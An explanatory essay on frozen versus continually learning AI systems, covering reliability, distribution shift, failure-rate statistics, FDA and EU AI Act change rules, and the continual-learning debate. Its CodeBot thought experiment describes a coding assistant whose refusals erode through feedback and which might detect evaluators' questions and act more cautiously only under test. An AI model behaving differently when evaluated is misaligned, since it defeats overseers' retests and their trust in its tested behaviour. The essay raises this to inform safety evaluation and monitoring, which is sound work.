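# Whether learned systems can separate forming models from applying them, and what this means for reliability

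## What it means to form a model and to apply it

Machine learning means fitting a computer program to data instead of writing its rules by hand. Most current systems use neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic operations. The weights are the numbers in those operations that training adjusts. A network for spam filtering, translation or conversation gets its weights during training, and people then use it with those weights unchanged, sometimes for months.

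Engineers often call a trained network a model. In cognitive science, the word also commonly means a representation of how some part of the world works that can answer more than one question. A street map is a model in this sense because it can be used to find a route, estimate a distance or check whether two districts connect. Correct answers alone do not show that a system has such a model. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) describe a program that predicts every next board in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences. The program makes no mistakes, but they still think it unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game.

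Forming a model means inferring such a representation from data, and applying a model means using an existing one to predict, answer or act. Most learned systems form models during training and apply them afterwards. It is an open question whether this division is only a matter of timing, or whether a trained system can also form, inspect and correct its own models, and how far people can rely on it if it does.

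### The standard pipeline

Development starts with data: n examples, each an input xᵢ with its correct output yᵢ. The engineers choose a type of network f, whose output depends on the input and on the weights w, and a loss function L, which measures how far an output is from the correct one. Training then searches for the weights with the smallest average loss:

w* = argmin over w of (1/n) Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

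Statisticians call this average the empirical risk. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, in its chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, explains that it is a substitute for the expected loss over the whole population from which the examples came, which usually can't be computed. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, give nearly the same objective for networks that train on raw text or images, where a task generator turns each sample into an input and a target, such as a passage and the word that follows it.

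A delivery firm can form and apply a model with just two weights to predict trip times. It chooses the form minutes = a + b × km and uses squared error as the loss. In its records, trips of 2, 4 and 10 km took 11, 17 and 35 minutes. Training finds a = 5 and b = 3, which fit the three trips exactly, so the learned model is minutes = 5 + 3 × km. For a 5 km trip, it predicts 20 minutes.

Next the engineers freeze the weights, test the network on examples held out of training, and deploy it to users. From then on it behaves roughly like a function without side effects, as *Deploying a Model*, a textbook chapter from Carnegie Mellon University, describes. It stores nothing between calls, so any history it needs must be in the input.

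The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) sums up the sequence for large language models as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Developers release improved versions, but each is a separate project with its own data collection, training and tests. People therefore use the same model that evaluators tested. It also means, as Dupoux and colleagues put it, that deployed systems learn "essentially nothing", and that human experts have to rebuild them when conditions change.

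Some firms shorten the cycle by retraining often. Google's *Production ML systems*, a course for engineers, contrasts training once with training continuously or at frequent intervals. Frequent training keeps a system current but requires constant building, testing and releasing. To illustrate the risk of training only once, the course describes a network trained on data for July and August to predict flower purchases. It works for several months, then fails badly around Valentine's Day.

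### When the data change

The flower network's problem was distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. The three most important kinds can be described using p(x), how often each input occurs; p(y), how often each output occurs; and p(y | x), how likely each output is given the input.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but p(y | x) stays the same. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of a classifier that is trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then meets cartoons of them. The delivery firm would face covariate shift if it opened a suburban branch, where trips would be longer but a kilometre would still take three minutes. In label shift, the frequencies of the outputs change, but the cases behind each output look the same as before. Course notes from the University of Pennsylvania cite COVID tests, where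 the share of positive results rose and fell in waves although the link between infection and a positive test stayed roughly constant. In concept shift, p(y | x) itself changes, so the same input now calls for a different output. These shifts often occur together. Raschka points out in *Machine Learning Q and AI* that a change in the inputs or in p(y | x) normally alters the output frequencies too, unless the two changes happen to cancel.

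Suppose a bridge closes in the delivery firm's city. A customer 5 km away by the usual road places an order, the formula predicts 20 minutes, and the driver takes 32. For a system whose only input is the usual distance, this is concept shift, because the same input now corresponds to a longer delivery time.

Concept shift is hard to detect. Google advises engineers to monitor the incoming data even for a network they train only once, but monitoring distances would not reveal the closure, since the orders look just like last week's. The closure shows up only in the recorded trip times. Concept shift is also harder to repair than covariate shift. Under covariate shift, engineers can give more weight to old training examples of the kind that has become common, provided the training data included some. For an abrupt concept shift, Dive into Deep Learning says it is hard to do better than collecting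 new labels and training from scratch, though a few update steps on new data may be enough when the change is gradual.

### Accuracy, robustness and predictability

Reliability means doing the intended task correctly across the conditions met in use, in a way that people can predict beforehand. That is more than a high score on a test. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow from aviation and nuclear engineering to measure it apart from accuracy, which is simply the share of tasks a system gets right. They measure robustness as accuracy under disturbed conditions divided by accuracy under normal ones, with a ceiling of 1. Predictability concerns whether a system's stated confidence matches its results, so that answers given with 80% confidence turn out right about 80% of the time. (They also measure consistency across repeated runs, and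 how much harm a failure does.)

The delivery formula shows how these can differ. Suppose its predictions are within five minutes of the true time on 95 of 100 ordinary trips, and on 57 of 100 after the closure. Its accuracy was excellent on the day of the test, but its robustness to this closure is 57/95, or 0.6. If the system also flagged trips across the river as uncertain, the dispatchers could phone those customers, and the firm would be much better off even though the predictions were no more accurate.

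Quanta Magazine reported a real example in 2025. Researchers from Harvard and MIT had trained a language model to give nearly perfect directions between any two points in Manhattan. When they blocked 1% of the streets at random, its performance collapsed, which should not have happened if it had a consistent internal map of the streets. General progress does not seem to close such gaps quickly. Rabanser and colleagues studied 15 language models released over 24 months and found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

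### Three places to form a model

The firm can put its new knowledge about the bridge into the weights, the context or an external artefact. The context is the text or other input a network receives at run time, including examples, notes and its own earlier output. An external artefact is a file, database, program or map outside the network. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues) sorts adaptive systems similarly, by what changes and how long the change lasts. Information in the context lasts for a session, an external artefact carries it from one session to the next, and a change to the weights persists without any artefact.

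Retraining changes the weights to reflect the closure. The firm gathers trips made since the closure and minimises the loss again. With distance as the only input, the model predicts the same time for every 5 km trip. If half of these trips cross the river and take 32 minutes while the other half still take 20, the prediction with the least squared error is 26 minutes, which is six minutes off for every one of them. The engineers can add an input for river crossings and fit minutes = 5 + 3 × km + 12 × crossing. This is correct for trips whose detour adds 12 minutes and wrong for the rest, and the firm has to retrain again when the bridge reopens.

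Such corrections are more delicate in large networks. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) observe in *Externalization in LLM Agents* that changing one fact in the weights, such as a country's head of state, requires retraining or a special editing method, and that either can disturb other abilities. In the extreme case, called catastrophic forgetting, training on something new destroys a network's earlier abilities.

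A note in the context can change a system's behaviour without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. The two-weight formula cannot take in a note, so suppose the firm uses a language model that receives each order together with the formula and a page of remarks. A dispatcher adds that the bridge is closed and that the usual detour is 4 km. The trip to Mill Street is now 9 km, so the formula gives 5 + 3 × 9 = 32 minutes. A remark that this trip takes 32 minutes would correct only one answer, whereas the remark about the closure and the detour lets the language model work out new times for many addresses. It still has to apply the remark to the right trips, and the correction is lost when the remark drops out of the context.

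Editing a map changes an external artefact. The map lists junctions and the lengths of the road segments between them, a search procedure finds the shortest route, and the formula converts its length into minutes. If someone deletes the bridge, the search returns 9 km for this customer and the formula gives 32 minutes. Every other trip over the river gets its own detour, while trips elsewhere keep their old times. Zhou and colleagues use maps to illustrate how an external aid changes the task itself by making hidden spatial relations visible.

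With the map, the closure is also no longer concept shift. The formula's input is now the distance driven, and each kilometre still takes three minutes, so the only change is that more trips are long. But editing the map can fix only errors in what the map represents. If diverted traffic slows the remaining bridge to four minutes per kilometre, deleting a segment does not help, because the three-minute figure is stored in the weights.

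The best place to store knowledge probably depends on the kind of knowledge. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) assigns records of single events to an external store, skills to the context or the weights, and durable general rules to the weights or another learned component. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) tested the context and the weights. They gave a small language model a stream of 109 related tasks in four software and simulated environments, and scored it on each task before it could learn from that task. Keeping earlier attempts in the context raised the average success rate from 28.8% to 49.4%. Adding weight updates that reinforced successful attempts raised it to 51.6%. With the context alone, the system looked things up less often but frequently skipped checks that the current task needed. The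 weight updates helped restore those checks.

### Four senses of separation

People who disagree about whether forming and applying a model are separate may mean different things by "separate". One meaning is separation in time, where training ends before use begins. The standard pipeline guarantees only this kind of separation, and only for the weights.

Structural separation means that the model is a distinct part of the system that an engineer can identify. A familiar example is model-based reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act towards a goal using a world model, which represents an environment's states and how they change. Dupoux and colleagues write the world model as M(s′ | s, a), the probability of the next state s′ given the present state s and an action a, and keep it separate from the policy, the rule for choosing actions. A planner is a procedure that queries M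 before acting. Li and colleagues remark that the designers of such systems decide where the model is and how it is learned. A single large network trained end to end has no part designated as the model.

Separation in function means that a model formed for one task also serves another. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, distinguish an instance model, such as a mental map of New York, from abstract knowledge such as everyday physics, which a person takes along when moving to another city. In simplified form, their account of learning is

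P(instance model | observations) ∝ P(observations | instance model) × P(instance model | abstract knowledge)

A candidate model is more plausible if it explains what the learner observes and fits what the learner already knows about places like the one being modeled. Good abstract knowledge rules out most candidates in advance, so a few observations can be enough. For example, someone who knows how roads and rivers work can suspect a problem at the bridge after just one late delivery and a glance at the map.

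Self-access is a system's ability to inspect and revise its own model. A dispatch system would have it if it could detect that trips over the river were running late, trace the error to one segment of its map and delete that segment. If only the staff can edit the map, the system lacks self-access.

A system can have one of these without the others.

| System | Time | Structure | Function | Self-access |
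|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery formula, fitted once | Yes | No | Barely | No |
| Delivery formula, refitted after every trip | No | No | Barely | No |
| Finished map with a route finder | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Map that the system corrects from its own trip records | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Frozen language model | Yes | No | Needs testing | Needs testing |

The formula barely counts as a model, because someone can invert it to work out that a driver covers 7 km in 26 minutes, but it can never find a route. Refitting it after every trip changes the numbers but gives the system no way to examine what they represent. We cannot tell from the frozen language model's design alone whether the network contains something it can use in a new task, or whether it can report on and correct what it contains.

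### Four views

Researchers and engineers favour different arrangements for forming and applying models. One view is that developers should form the model in training, then freeze and test it before anyone relies on it. Another is that a system should keep learning after release, updating its weights in response to what it encounters. A third is that a frozen network can form new models while it runs, using the information in its context. A fourth is that engineers should build the model as a separate part, such as a map, a program or a simulator, which people or the system can read and replace without changing the rest.

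## The case for fixing a model before it is used

The main argument for freezing a network is that its test results continue to apply to the network people use. Its faults remain but don't change, so engineers can reproduce a failure that a user reports and warn everyone else who has the same version.

Much of the practical work around AI systems depends on a model staying fixed while it is used, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues in its essay of January 2026. A version number such as GPT-4-0613 identifies one set of weights, so two people who cite it mean the same network. A model card, the document in which a developer describes a network's abilities and limits, stays accurate while that version is in use. When a system causes harm, investigators can look for the cause in its training or in how someone used it, without asking what it learned between training and the harm.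 Auditors need access once per version, whereas they would have to follow the data, updates and current weights of a system that kept learning indefinitely.

### A coding assistant that learns from its users

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, to show what could go wrong if a model is not frozen before release. Before release, evaluators find that it refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known vulnerabilities and writes secure code by default. After release, its weights update whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion.

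When CodeBot refuses a request, some users object that they are security professionals who need the code for a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. Often this is true, and many of the others are just annoyed developers. If the updates favour whatever satisfies users, the weights come to reflect the fact that people who push back usually have a good reason. Over thousands of conversations, CodeBot refuses less and less, although nobody has attacked it. Six months later, the finding that it refuses to write malware may be false, and no new version has been released to prompt a retest.

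CodeBot could drift in other ways too. Security researchers who discuss vulnerabilities with it for legitimate reasons might make it better at exploiting them. It might also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that evaluators ask, and behave more cautiously when answering them. That would be the worst case for evaluators, because repeating the original test would not reveal the change.

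CodeBot is a thought experiment, and how far weight updates erode refusals in real systems would have to be measured. But catastrophic forgetting could plausibly remove refusals as well as skills, because developers train a network to refuse by adjusting the same weights that later updates change. The damage would also be hard to undo, since nobody knows a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from the weights, whereas operators can delete a harmful document that a system retrieves.

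For this reason the essay sets aside systems that only look up documents or earlier chats. Pacchiardi and colleagues, by contrast, object to treating systems as frozen artefacts even when the weights stay the same, because in-context learning and memory features already let behaviour change after release. They seem right, since a CodeBot with frozen weights might also start to refuse less if it kept a growing file of notes about how trustworthy its users are. To keep the released system identical to the tested one, developers would have to fix its instructions, tools and memory along with its weights.

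### What 3,000 clean tests establish

Statistics gives the argument a more exact form. Suppose evaluators draw 3,000 requests independently and at random from the kind that users send, and CodeBot handles all of them correctly. Let p be the probability that it fails on a single request. It passes one test with probability 1 − p and all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean record can't prove that p is zero, but it does count against any value of p that would have made such a record very unlikely. With the usual threshold of 5%, the largest value that remains plausible is the solution of

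(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

With n = 3,000, the evaluators can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. This guarantee is modest, because a service that handles a million requests a day could still fail on up to 1,000 of them. A bound of one in a million would take three million clean tests.

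Besides independent tests, the bound needs two assumptions: the system stays fixed, and so does the distribution of inputs. Both are visible when p is written as an average over types of request,

p = Σₓ q(x) f(x)

where q(x) is the share of requests of type x and f(x) is how often the system fails on that type.

Learning changes f, so if CodeBot updates every night, evaluators can't infer anything about Tuesday's network from Monday's 3,000 clean tests alone. To get the same guarantee each day, they need 3,000 new tests each day. They also have to keep those tests out of the data CodeBot learns from, or it may learn to pass them without becoming safer.

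Freezing keeps f constant, but q can still change. Suppose users argue with a refusal in 0.1% of test requests, and CodeBot gives in half the time and never fails otherwise. The failure rate is then 0.05%, and CodeBot has about a 22% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. If users argue with a refusal in 4% of requests in actual use, the failure rate is 2%, twenty times the bound, even though the network is the same and the evaluators made no mistake. Frozen networks also surprise their testers for other reasons.

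Such a distribution shift can have an outside cause, such as a hospital's new X-ray machine that produces images in a different format. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) adds that a system can also cause the shift itself, through a feedback loop in which its outputs influence its later inputs. Users who discover that arguing with CodeBot works will probably argue more. This can happen with a frozen network too, but in a learning system the altered requests also become training data, so f and q change together. The statistical case for freezing is therefore that it guarantees one of the two assumptions, so operators only have to monitor the inputs.

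### Changes that regulators approve in advance

Safety regulation often depends on separating development from use, because someone has to assess a product before it goes on sale. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that current AI rules assume this separation. United States rules for medical devices and European Union rules for high-risk systems assume it only partly, since they let a system change after approval if its maker described the changes beforehand.

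The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed this arrangement for medical software in a 2019 discussion paper. Its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended modifications, include a protocol for developing, validating and implementing them, and assess their impact. According to the 2024 edition of the guidance, the protocol should cover data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. For example, a maker of software that classifies skin lesions could plan to retrain it on images from a new camera, and state in advance which test images it will use and what accuracy the retrained network must reach on them.

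The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the manufacturer can then make the covered changes without a new marketing application for each. Healthcare Dive reports that the changes must be specific enough to verify and must stay within the device's intended use. Plans can cover both updates that need a human decision and updates that software makes automatically, which the National Law Review equates with continuous learning. The guidance isn't binding, and manufacturers may take another route that satisfies the law.

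The EU's AI Act places its strictest requirements on high-risk systems, which include tools for recruitment and credit scoring as well as AI in many regulated products. Providers must show through a conformity assessment that such a system meets the requirements, and for most of the listed uses they carry out the assessment themselves. *Article 43* requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes do not count if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation. That documentation must also explain how the system will remain compliant as it changes.

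The European Commission's text of *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. If they continue to learn, their developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* gives the example of a hiring system that is biased against a demographic group. The system's recommendations reduce that group's chances of a job, and if the firm then retrains the system on its own output, the bias grows.

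Both jurisdictions now fix the plan and allow the network to change within it. This works well for retraining that engineers schedule and test, but poorly for CodeBot, because nobody planned for its refusals to erode and no one would have listed that change in a document. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), notes that learning in use must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. But providers choose how broadly to draw up that assessment, and a broad one spares them later reassessments.

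CERRE also describes cases where the boundary is unclear. An employer might periodically retrain a recruitment system on the latest twelve months of applications. The data are of the same kind as before, but the system's performance may shift slightly between demographic groups. In another case, a hospital uses one AI system to score surgical risk and a second to monitor patients on the ward, with alarm thresholds based on the first system's scores. The first system's maker recalibrates it under an approved plan declared in advance, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. This changes the distribution of scores the monitoring system receives, which was assumed to be fixed, so that system may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

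These EU rules do not yet fully apply. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, shows that legislators postponed the high-risk requirements in July 2026 and left the exception for learning systems unchanged. The requirements, including Article 15, now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Article 43 was not postponed, so it keeps the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026, but it governs assessments against those requirements and will probably have little effect before they apply. Most systems already on the market when the requirements take effect will be subject to them only if their design later changes significantly, which gives providers a legal reason to leave older systems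 unchanged. According to CERRE, the Commission's AI Office was still developing guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification as of June 2026.

### Proposals for systems that keep changing

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes four ideas for systems whose changes nobody can list in advance. One is drift bounds, which would require a deployed system to stay within a measurable distance of the one that evaluators tested. Moving too far would trigger a new evaluation.

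Suppose we measure the distance between a tested network and its updated version as the share d of requests on which they behave differently. If the tested network fails on at most 0.1% of requests, the updated one fails on at most 0.1% + d, because it can add failures only where its behaviour differs. To keep the total below 0.2%, d must be below 0.1%, and by the earlier calculation, showing this takes 3,000 comparisons without a single difference. (Each bound holds with 95% confidence, so both together hold with at least 90%.) Comparisons take less human work than full tests, because software can run both networks and people need to look only at the cases where they differ. But someone has to decide what counts as a difference, since a language model can phrase the same refusal in many ways. A bound this tight would also block most useful learning, because correcting a mistake changes the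 network's behaviour too.

Update logs would record what a system learned from its use, so investigators could reconstruct how its behaviour changed. They would help most when a few bad examples caused the damage. CodeBot's log would instead contain thousands of reasonable requests whose combined effect caused the fault.

Developers could also separate a stable part of the network, which holds the safety behaviour, from a part that learns. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes a common technique that resembles this, low-rank adaptation, in which engineers add small layers of trainable weights to a frozen network. They can recover the original network by removing the layers. But the layers affect the output while they are in place, so the combined system may not refuse everything the frozen network refused. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a forum post,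 suggests that developers could repair the system daily by briefly retraining it on its intended character before redeploying it.

Continuous certification would replace a single approval with ongoing monitoring, so regulators would see the system's behaviour in real time. The AI Act partly does this by requiring providers to monitor their systems after sale. Its recital 155 (as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) presents this monitoring as key to addressing risks from systems that continue to learn. Behavioural tests would still be slow and expensive to repeat after every update, so the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests examining the network's internals as well. If researchers had identified, say, 50 internal features that produce refusals, software could check that they were still there after each batch of updates, and perhaps detect damage before it affected behaviour.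 However, current methods for finding such features assume a network that does not change.

The essay makes four proposals but acknowledges that "none of these are fully developed". It argues that there is still time to work on them because developers of the most advanced systems have not yet introduced learning of this kind at scale.

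## The case for learning that continues after release

Some researchers think developers should let systems keep learning in use, because a frozen network becomes less suited to its surroundings as they change. Dupoux and colleagues, who made this case in March 2026, see learning without human help as essential to reliability, whereas defenders of freezing see it as a threat.

### Why a larger training set is not enough

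Dupoux and colleagues complain that AI developers have outsourced learning to engineers. The engineers collect and clean the data, choose the loss function, decide the order of the training stages and check the results. If the finished network is then used on data unlike its training data, they can fine-tune it by training it further on data from the new setting. Dupoux and colleagues call this a step in the right direction, but it takes a lot of human work and may fail because nobody designed the network to adapt easily. Full retraining can't replace fine-tuning, because it costs too much to repeat often (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Static Models*).

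Dupoux and colleagues argue that training on far more data from the start can't avoid the problem, because real data keep changing and are heavy-tailed, meaning that there are always rare cases nobody has recorded.

Suppose the delivery firm's trips fall into many kinds of situation with a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the k-th most common kind has a probability proportional to 1/k². After n recorded trips, the chance that the next trip is of a kind not in the records is about 0.69/√n. This chance is 0.69% after 10,000 trips and 0.069% after a million, so a hundred times as much data makes unfamiliar trips only ten times rarer.

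More data helps with rare cases, but slowly. Learning in use might not do better, because the system would still be unprepared for each new kind of case, and a very rare one may never recur. Lasting change is the stronger reason to keep learning after release. Trips recorded before the bridge closed can't contain the new trip times, however many there are, but a system that learns from the first few late deliveries can benefit for as long as the bridge stays closed.

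### Systems A, B and M

Dupoux and colleagues propose a system that does the engineers' work itself. Their design has two parts that learn, System A and System B, and a controller called System M.

System A learns by observation. It forms a model of its surroundings by predicting parts of its input from other parts, as a language model does in training. Infants do something similar. At six months they can tell monkey faces apart as well as human ones, but by nine months they have specialised in human faces. This kind of learning works well with huge amounts of data, but someone has to select the data, and it is hard to distinguish causes from correlations by observation alone.

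System B learns by action. It tries things out and adjusts its policy π to increase the expected total reward,

J(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]

where r(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Children learn to walk like this, by rolling, crawling and falling over. System B can discover new solutions, but it needs a great many attempts and a well-defined reward.

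Each system can help with the other's weakness. System A can give System B a compact description of the situation and a world model for testing actions before taking them. It can also supply a curiosity reward that is high where its predictions are poor. System B can collect better data for System A, for instance by pointing a camera at something unclear or intervening to see what causes what.

System M selects which of the other two systems runs, on what data, and whether that system learns or only applies what it has learned. It takes in a few summary signals, such as prediction error and uncertainty, rather than images or text, and it opens or closes the connections between the sensors, the two systems and a memory of past episodes. Dupoux and colleagues compare this with sleep, when the brain shuts out most sensory input, blocks movement and learns by replaying memories.

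At the delivery firm, System A would predict trip times, and System M would do the job that the firm's engineers do now. When trips over the river began to run late, System A's prediction error would rise, and System M would send it the recent trips as training data, mixed with older ones to keep its predictions accurate for the rest of the city. System M could also have System B send one driver over a different bridge to time that route.

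System M does not learn while the system is in use. Dupoux and colleagues propose giving it a fixed table of rules, like the ones evolution has built into animals. Their design therefore still separates forming from applying, but at a higher level, because the rules for learning are fixed beforehand while the models of the world keep changing. This might help auditors, who could examine System M once, but they would still not know in advance which models Systems A and B will form.

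### Choosing the starting state

The three systems depend on one another from the beginning. System A needs the data that System B's actions produce, System B needs System A's predictions to act sensibly, and System M needs meaningful error signals from both. Dupoux and colleagues therefore propose a two-level optimisation modelled on evolution and individual development.

A set of numbers φ, comparable to a genome, determines the starting states A₀ and B₀ and the permanent controller M. The inner level is one simulated life of K learning steps:

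(Aᵢ₊₁, Bᵢ₊₁) = Update(M, Aᵢ, Bᵢ, environment)

The outer level scores each life with a loss L and searches for the φ that gives the best score:

φ* = argmin over φ of L(A₀ … A_K, B₀ … B_K)

Because L covers a system's whole life, a system that starts badly but learns fast can beat one that starts well but never improves. Engineers would write only L and the environments by hand.

An entire life provides just one data point for the outer level, so Dupoux and colleagues expect the search to need millions of lives with millions of data points each, or at least 10¹² data points in total. The simulated environments would have to be realistic and run faster than real time.

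Researchers have built some parts of this design. The programs MuZero and Dreamer combine a learned world model with planning and play games at a superhuman level, and other programs replay the experiences they predicted worst. Engineers still set the training recipe for all of these programs. Nobody has built a complete System M or run the two-level search on all three systems together. Dupoux and colleagues call their design a blueprint, report no experiments with it and think that fully autonomous learning is probably decades away. They also accept that a system with more freedom to explore is harder to keep to its intended goals. Their proposal shows how much learning after release would require, but there is no evidence yet that such a system would be more reliable than one that engineers retrain.

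### Learning from experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, reach a similar conclusion, but their concern is that human data are running out. They argue that in mathematics, coding and science, systems have already learned most of what they can from existing human data, which can't include discoveries that nobody has made. Their main example is AlphaProof, a program that proves theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, generated 100 million more by interacting with a formal proving system, and went on to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

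Silver and Sutton also argue from history. A system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each of these views by testing their ideas against the world, and Silver and Sutton think an AI system has to do the same.

Silver and Sutton's "Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes agents that learn from one long stream of experience instead of many separate conversations. A health assistant, for example, could follow a user's sleep and activity for months. It would use a world model to predict how a recommendation will affect the user's heart rate, and correct the model when its predictions were wrong. Its reward would come from measured results, whereas developers today often rely on an expert's opinion of the advice. User feedback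 could also change which measurements count, so people could correct a badly chosen goal.

Silver and Sutton see some safety benefits in learning that continues after release. A fixed system can stop suiting its surroundings when hardware breaks or a pandemic changes how people live, while a learning agent could adjust. It could also detect that its behaviour is upsetting people and change that behaviour. But CodeBot, the imaginary coding assistant, came to refuse less by responding to feedback in this way. Such feedback makes a system safer only if the reward separates complaints that should change its behaviour from those that shouldn't. Silver and Sutton admit that this isn't guaranteed, and that agents which act alone for long periods give people fewer chances to step in.

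AlphaProof is good evidence that a system can learn more from its own attempts than from human examples. It is weaker evidence for learning after release, because a proof checker verifies every attempt exactly and users do not. Silver and Sutton also count adapting through context as learning from experience, so an agent with frozen weights and a good memory could do part of what they argue for.

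### Whether the missing ability is a bottleneck

*Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025) brought the dispute to a wider public. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. He rated them five out of ten at these tasks, but called it a "huge huge problem" that they did not improve with practice. After a few corrections, a language model would start to make good suggestions for an essay, but it lost everything it had learned about his taste when the session ended.

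Patel compares working with a model that doesn't learn after release to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. The teacher sends each student away at the first mistake and gives the next one written notes on what went wrong. No notes would be good enough for a beginner to play well. Patel estimated that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 a system would be able to learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

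Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that continual learning is important. He argued that people know rather little and rely on learning as they go. He imagined a future system as a superintelligent 15-year-old that goes out to learn to be a programmer or a doctor. But he also said that a lot depends on understanding reliable generalisation, the ability to do well on cases unlike those a learner has seen. Unlike Patel, he didn't call the lack of continual learning the main obstacle.

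Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied to Patel on the Big Technology Podcast (2025) that ten million Nobel-level scientists who couldn't take in anything new would still make many breakthroughs, so AI could transform the economy even if nobody solved the problem. That may be true, but it is less reassuring about reliability, because ten million copies that can't learn would keep making the same mistakes.

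Amodei also thought the problem was probably "not as difficult as it seems". Two years earlier, reasoning had looked like a fundamental obstacle, but developers had since largely overcome it with reinforcement learning. He mentioned possible evidence that the obstacle of continual learning would be overcome too, but did not describe it. His colleague Sholto Douglas went further. Transformer quotes him predicting that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026.

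### Long contexts, retrieval and notes

Part of Amodei's confidence comes from in-context learning. In early 2026, he told Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a coding agent can read a firm's whole codebase into its context, while a new employee might need six months to understand it. He called this kind of learning a little weaker and more short-term than a person's, but thought it might be enough when combined with broad training beforehand. He had told the Big Technology Podcast that nothing prevents a context of 100 million words, roughly what a person hears in a lifetime. That would be at least fifty times as long as the largest contexts Transformer described in early 2026, which held one to two million tokens, or word fragments.

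The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz claims that language models could transform society without human-like learning. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Transformer, makes the stronger claim that developers only need to keep scaling up current systems to get something indistinguishable from human learning.

Patel replied to Amodei that programming is a special case, because the codebase is a written record of most of what a newcomer needs to know. A video editor's feel for an audience isn't written down anywhere. Summaries also lose information. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, condenses long sessions into a summary, and Patel has seen it undo a hard-won improvement because the summary left out the reason for it. He added that users find language models make poorer use of very long contexts. Amodei answered that this can happen when developers train a network on short contexts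 and then offer longer ones, and called it an engineering problem.

In tests by Mirtaheri and colleagues, most of the improvement came from keeping earlier attempts in the context, and updating the weights added only a little more. This supports Amodei's view for tasks where text can capture what happened in an attempt. It is weak evidence about Patel's editor, whose most useful knowledge may be hard to put into words.

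### What laboratories had released

The products that Transformer described in early 2026 adapted mostly through stored notes. Claude kept information from earlier chats in a separate database and looked it up when needed. Praise from a user did not change its weights. Google let business customers adapt its Gemini models by training small extra layers, but the customers had to start the training and supply the data, so people still did System M's job. Social media recommendation systems came closer to continual learning, since they adjust to each user's interests in real time.

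Google researchers had also built HOPE, an experimental network in which some weights update quickly during use and others slowly. Its largest version had 1.3 billion weights, compared with an estimated trillion in Gemini 3 Pro. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that HOPE was no breakthrough and probably just made the network forget a little less. He said one of the remaining problems is that people still have to supply neatly packaged data.

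In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel noted that laboratories were training specific skills into their networks before release, which would be unnecessary if the networks could soon learn on the job. He thought this showed that the laboratories didn't expect a solution soon. The evidence is suggestive at best, since a company that did expect one might still train in skills while it waited. He also predicted, on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, that laboratories would release something in 2026 that they called continual learning, but that learning at a human level could take another five to ten years.

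Douglas's prediction covers the period to the end of 2026, and as of early October there is no good public evidence that it has come true. Amodei said in early 2026 that there was a good chance of a solution within a year or two, so Anthropic had presumably not found one by then. The detailed accounts of products date from the first months of the year, so they can't rule out a later success.

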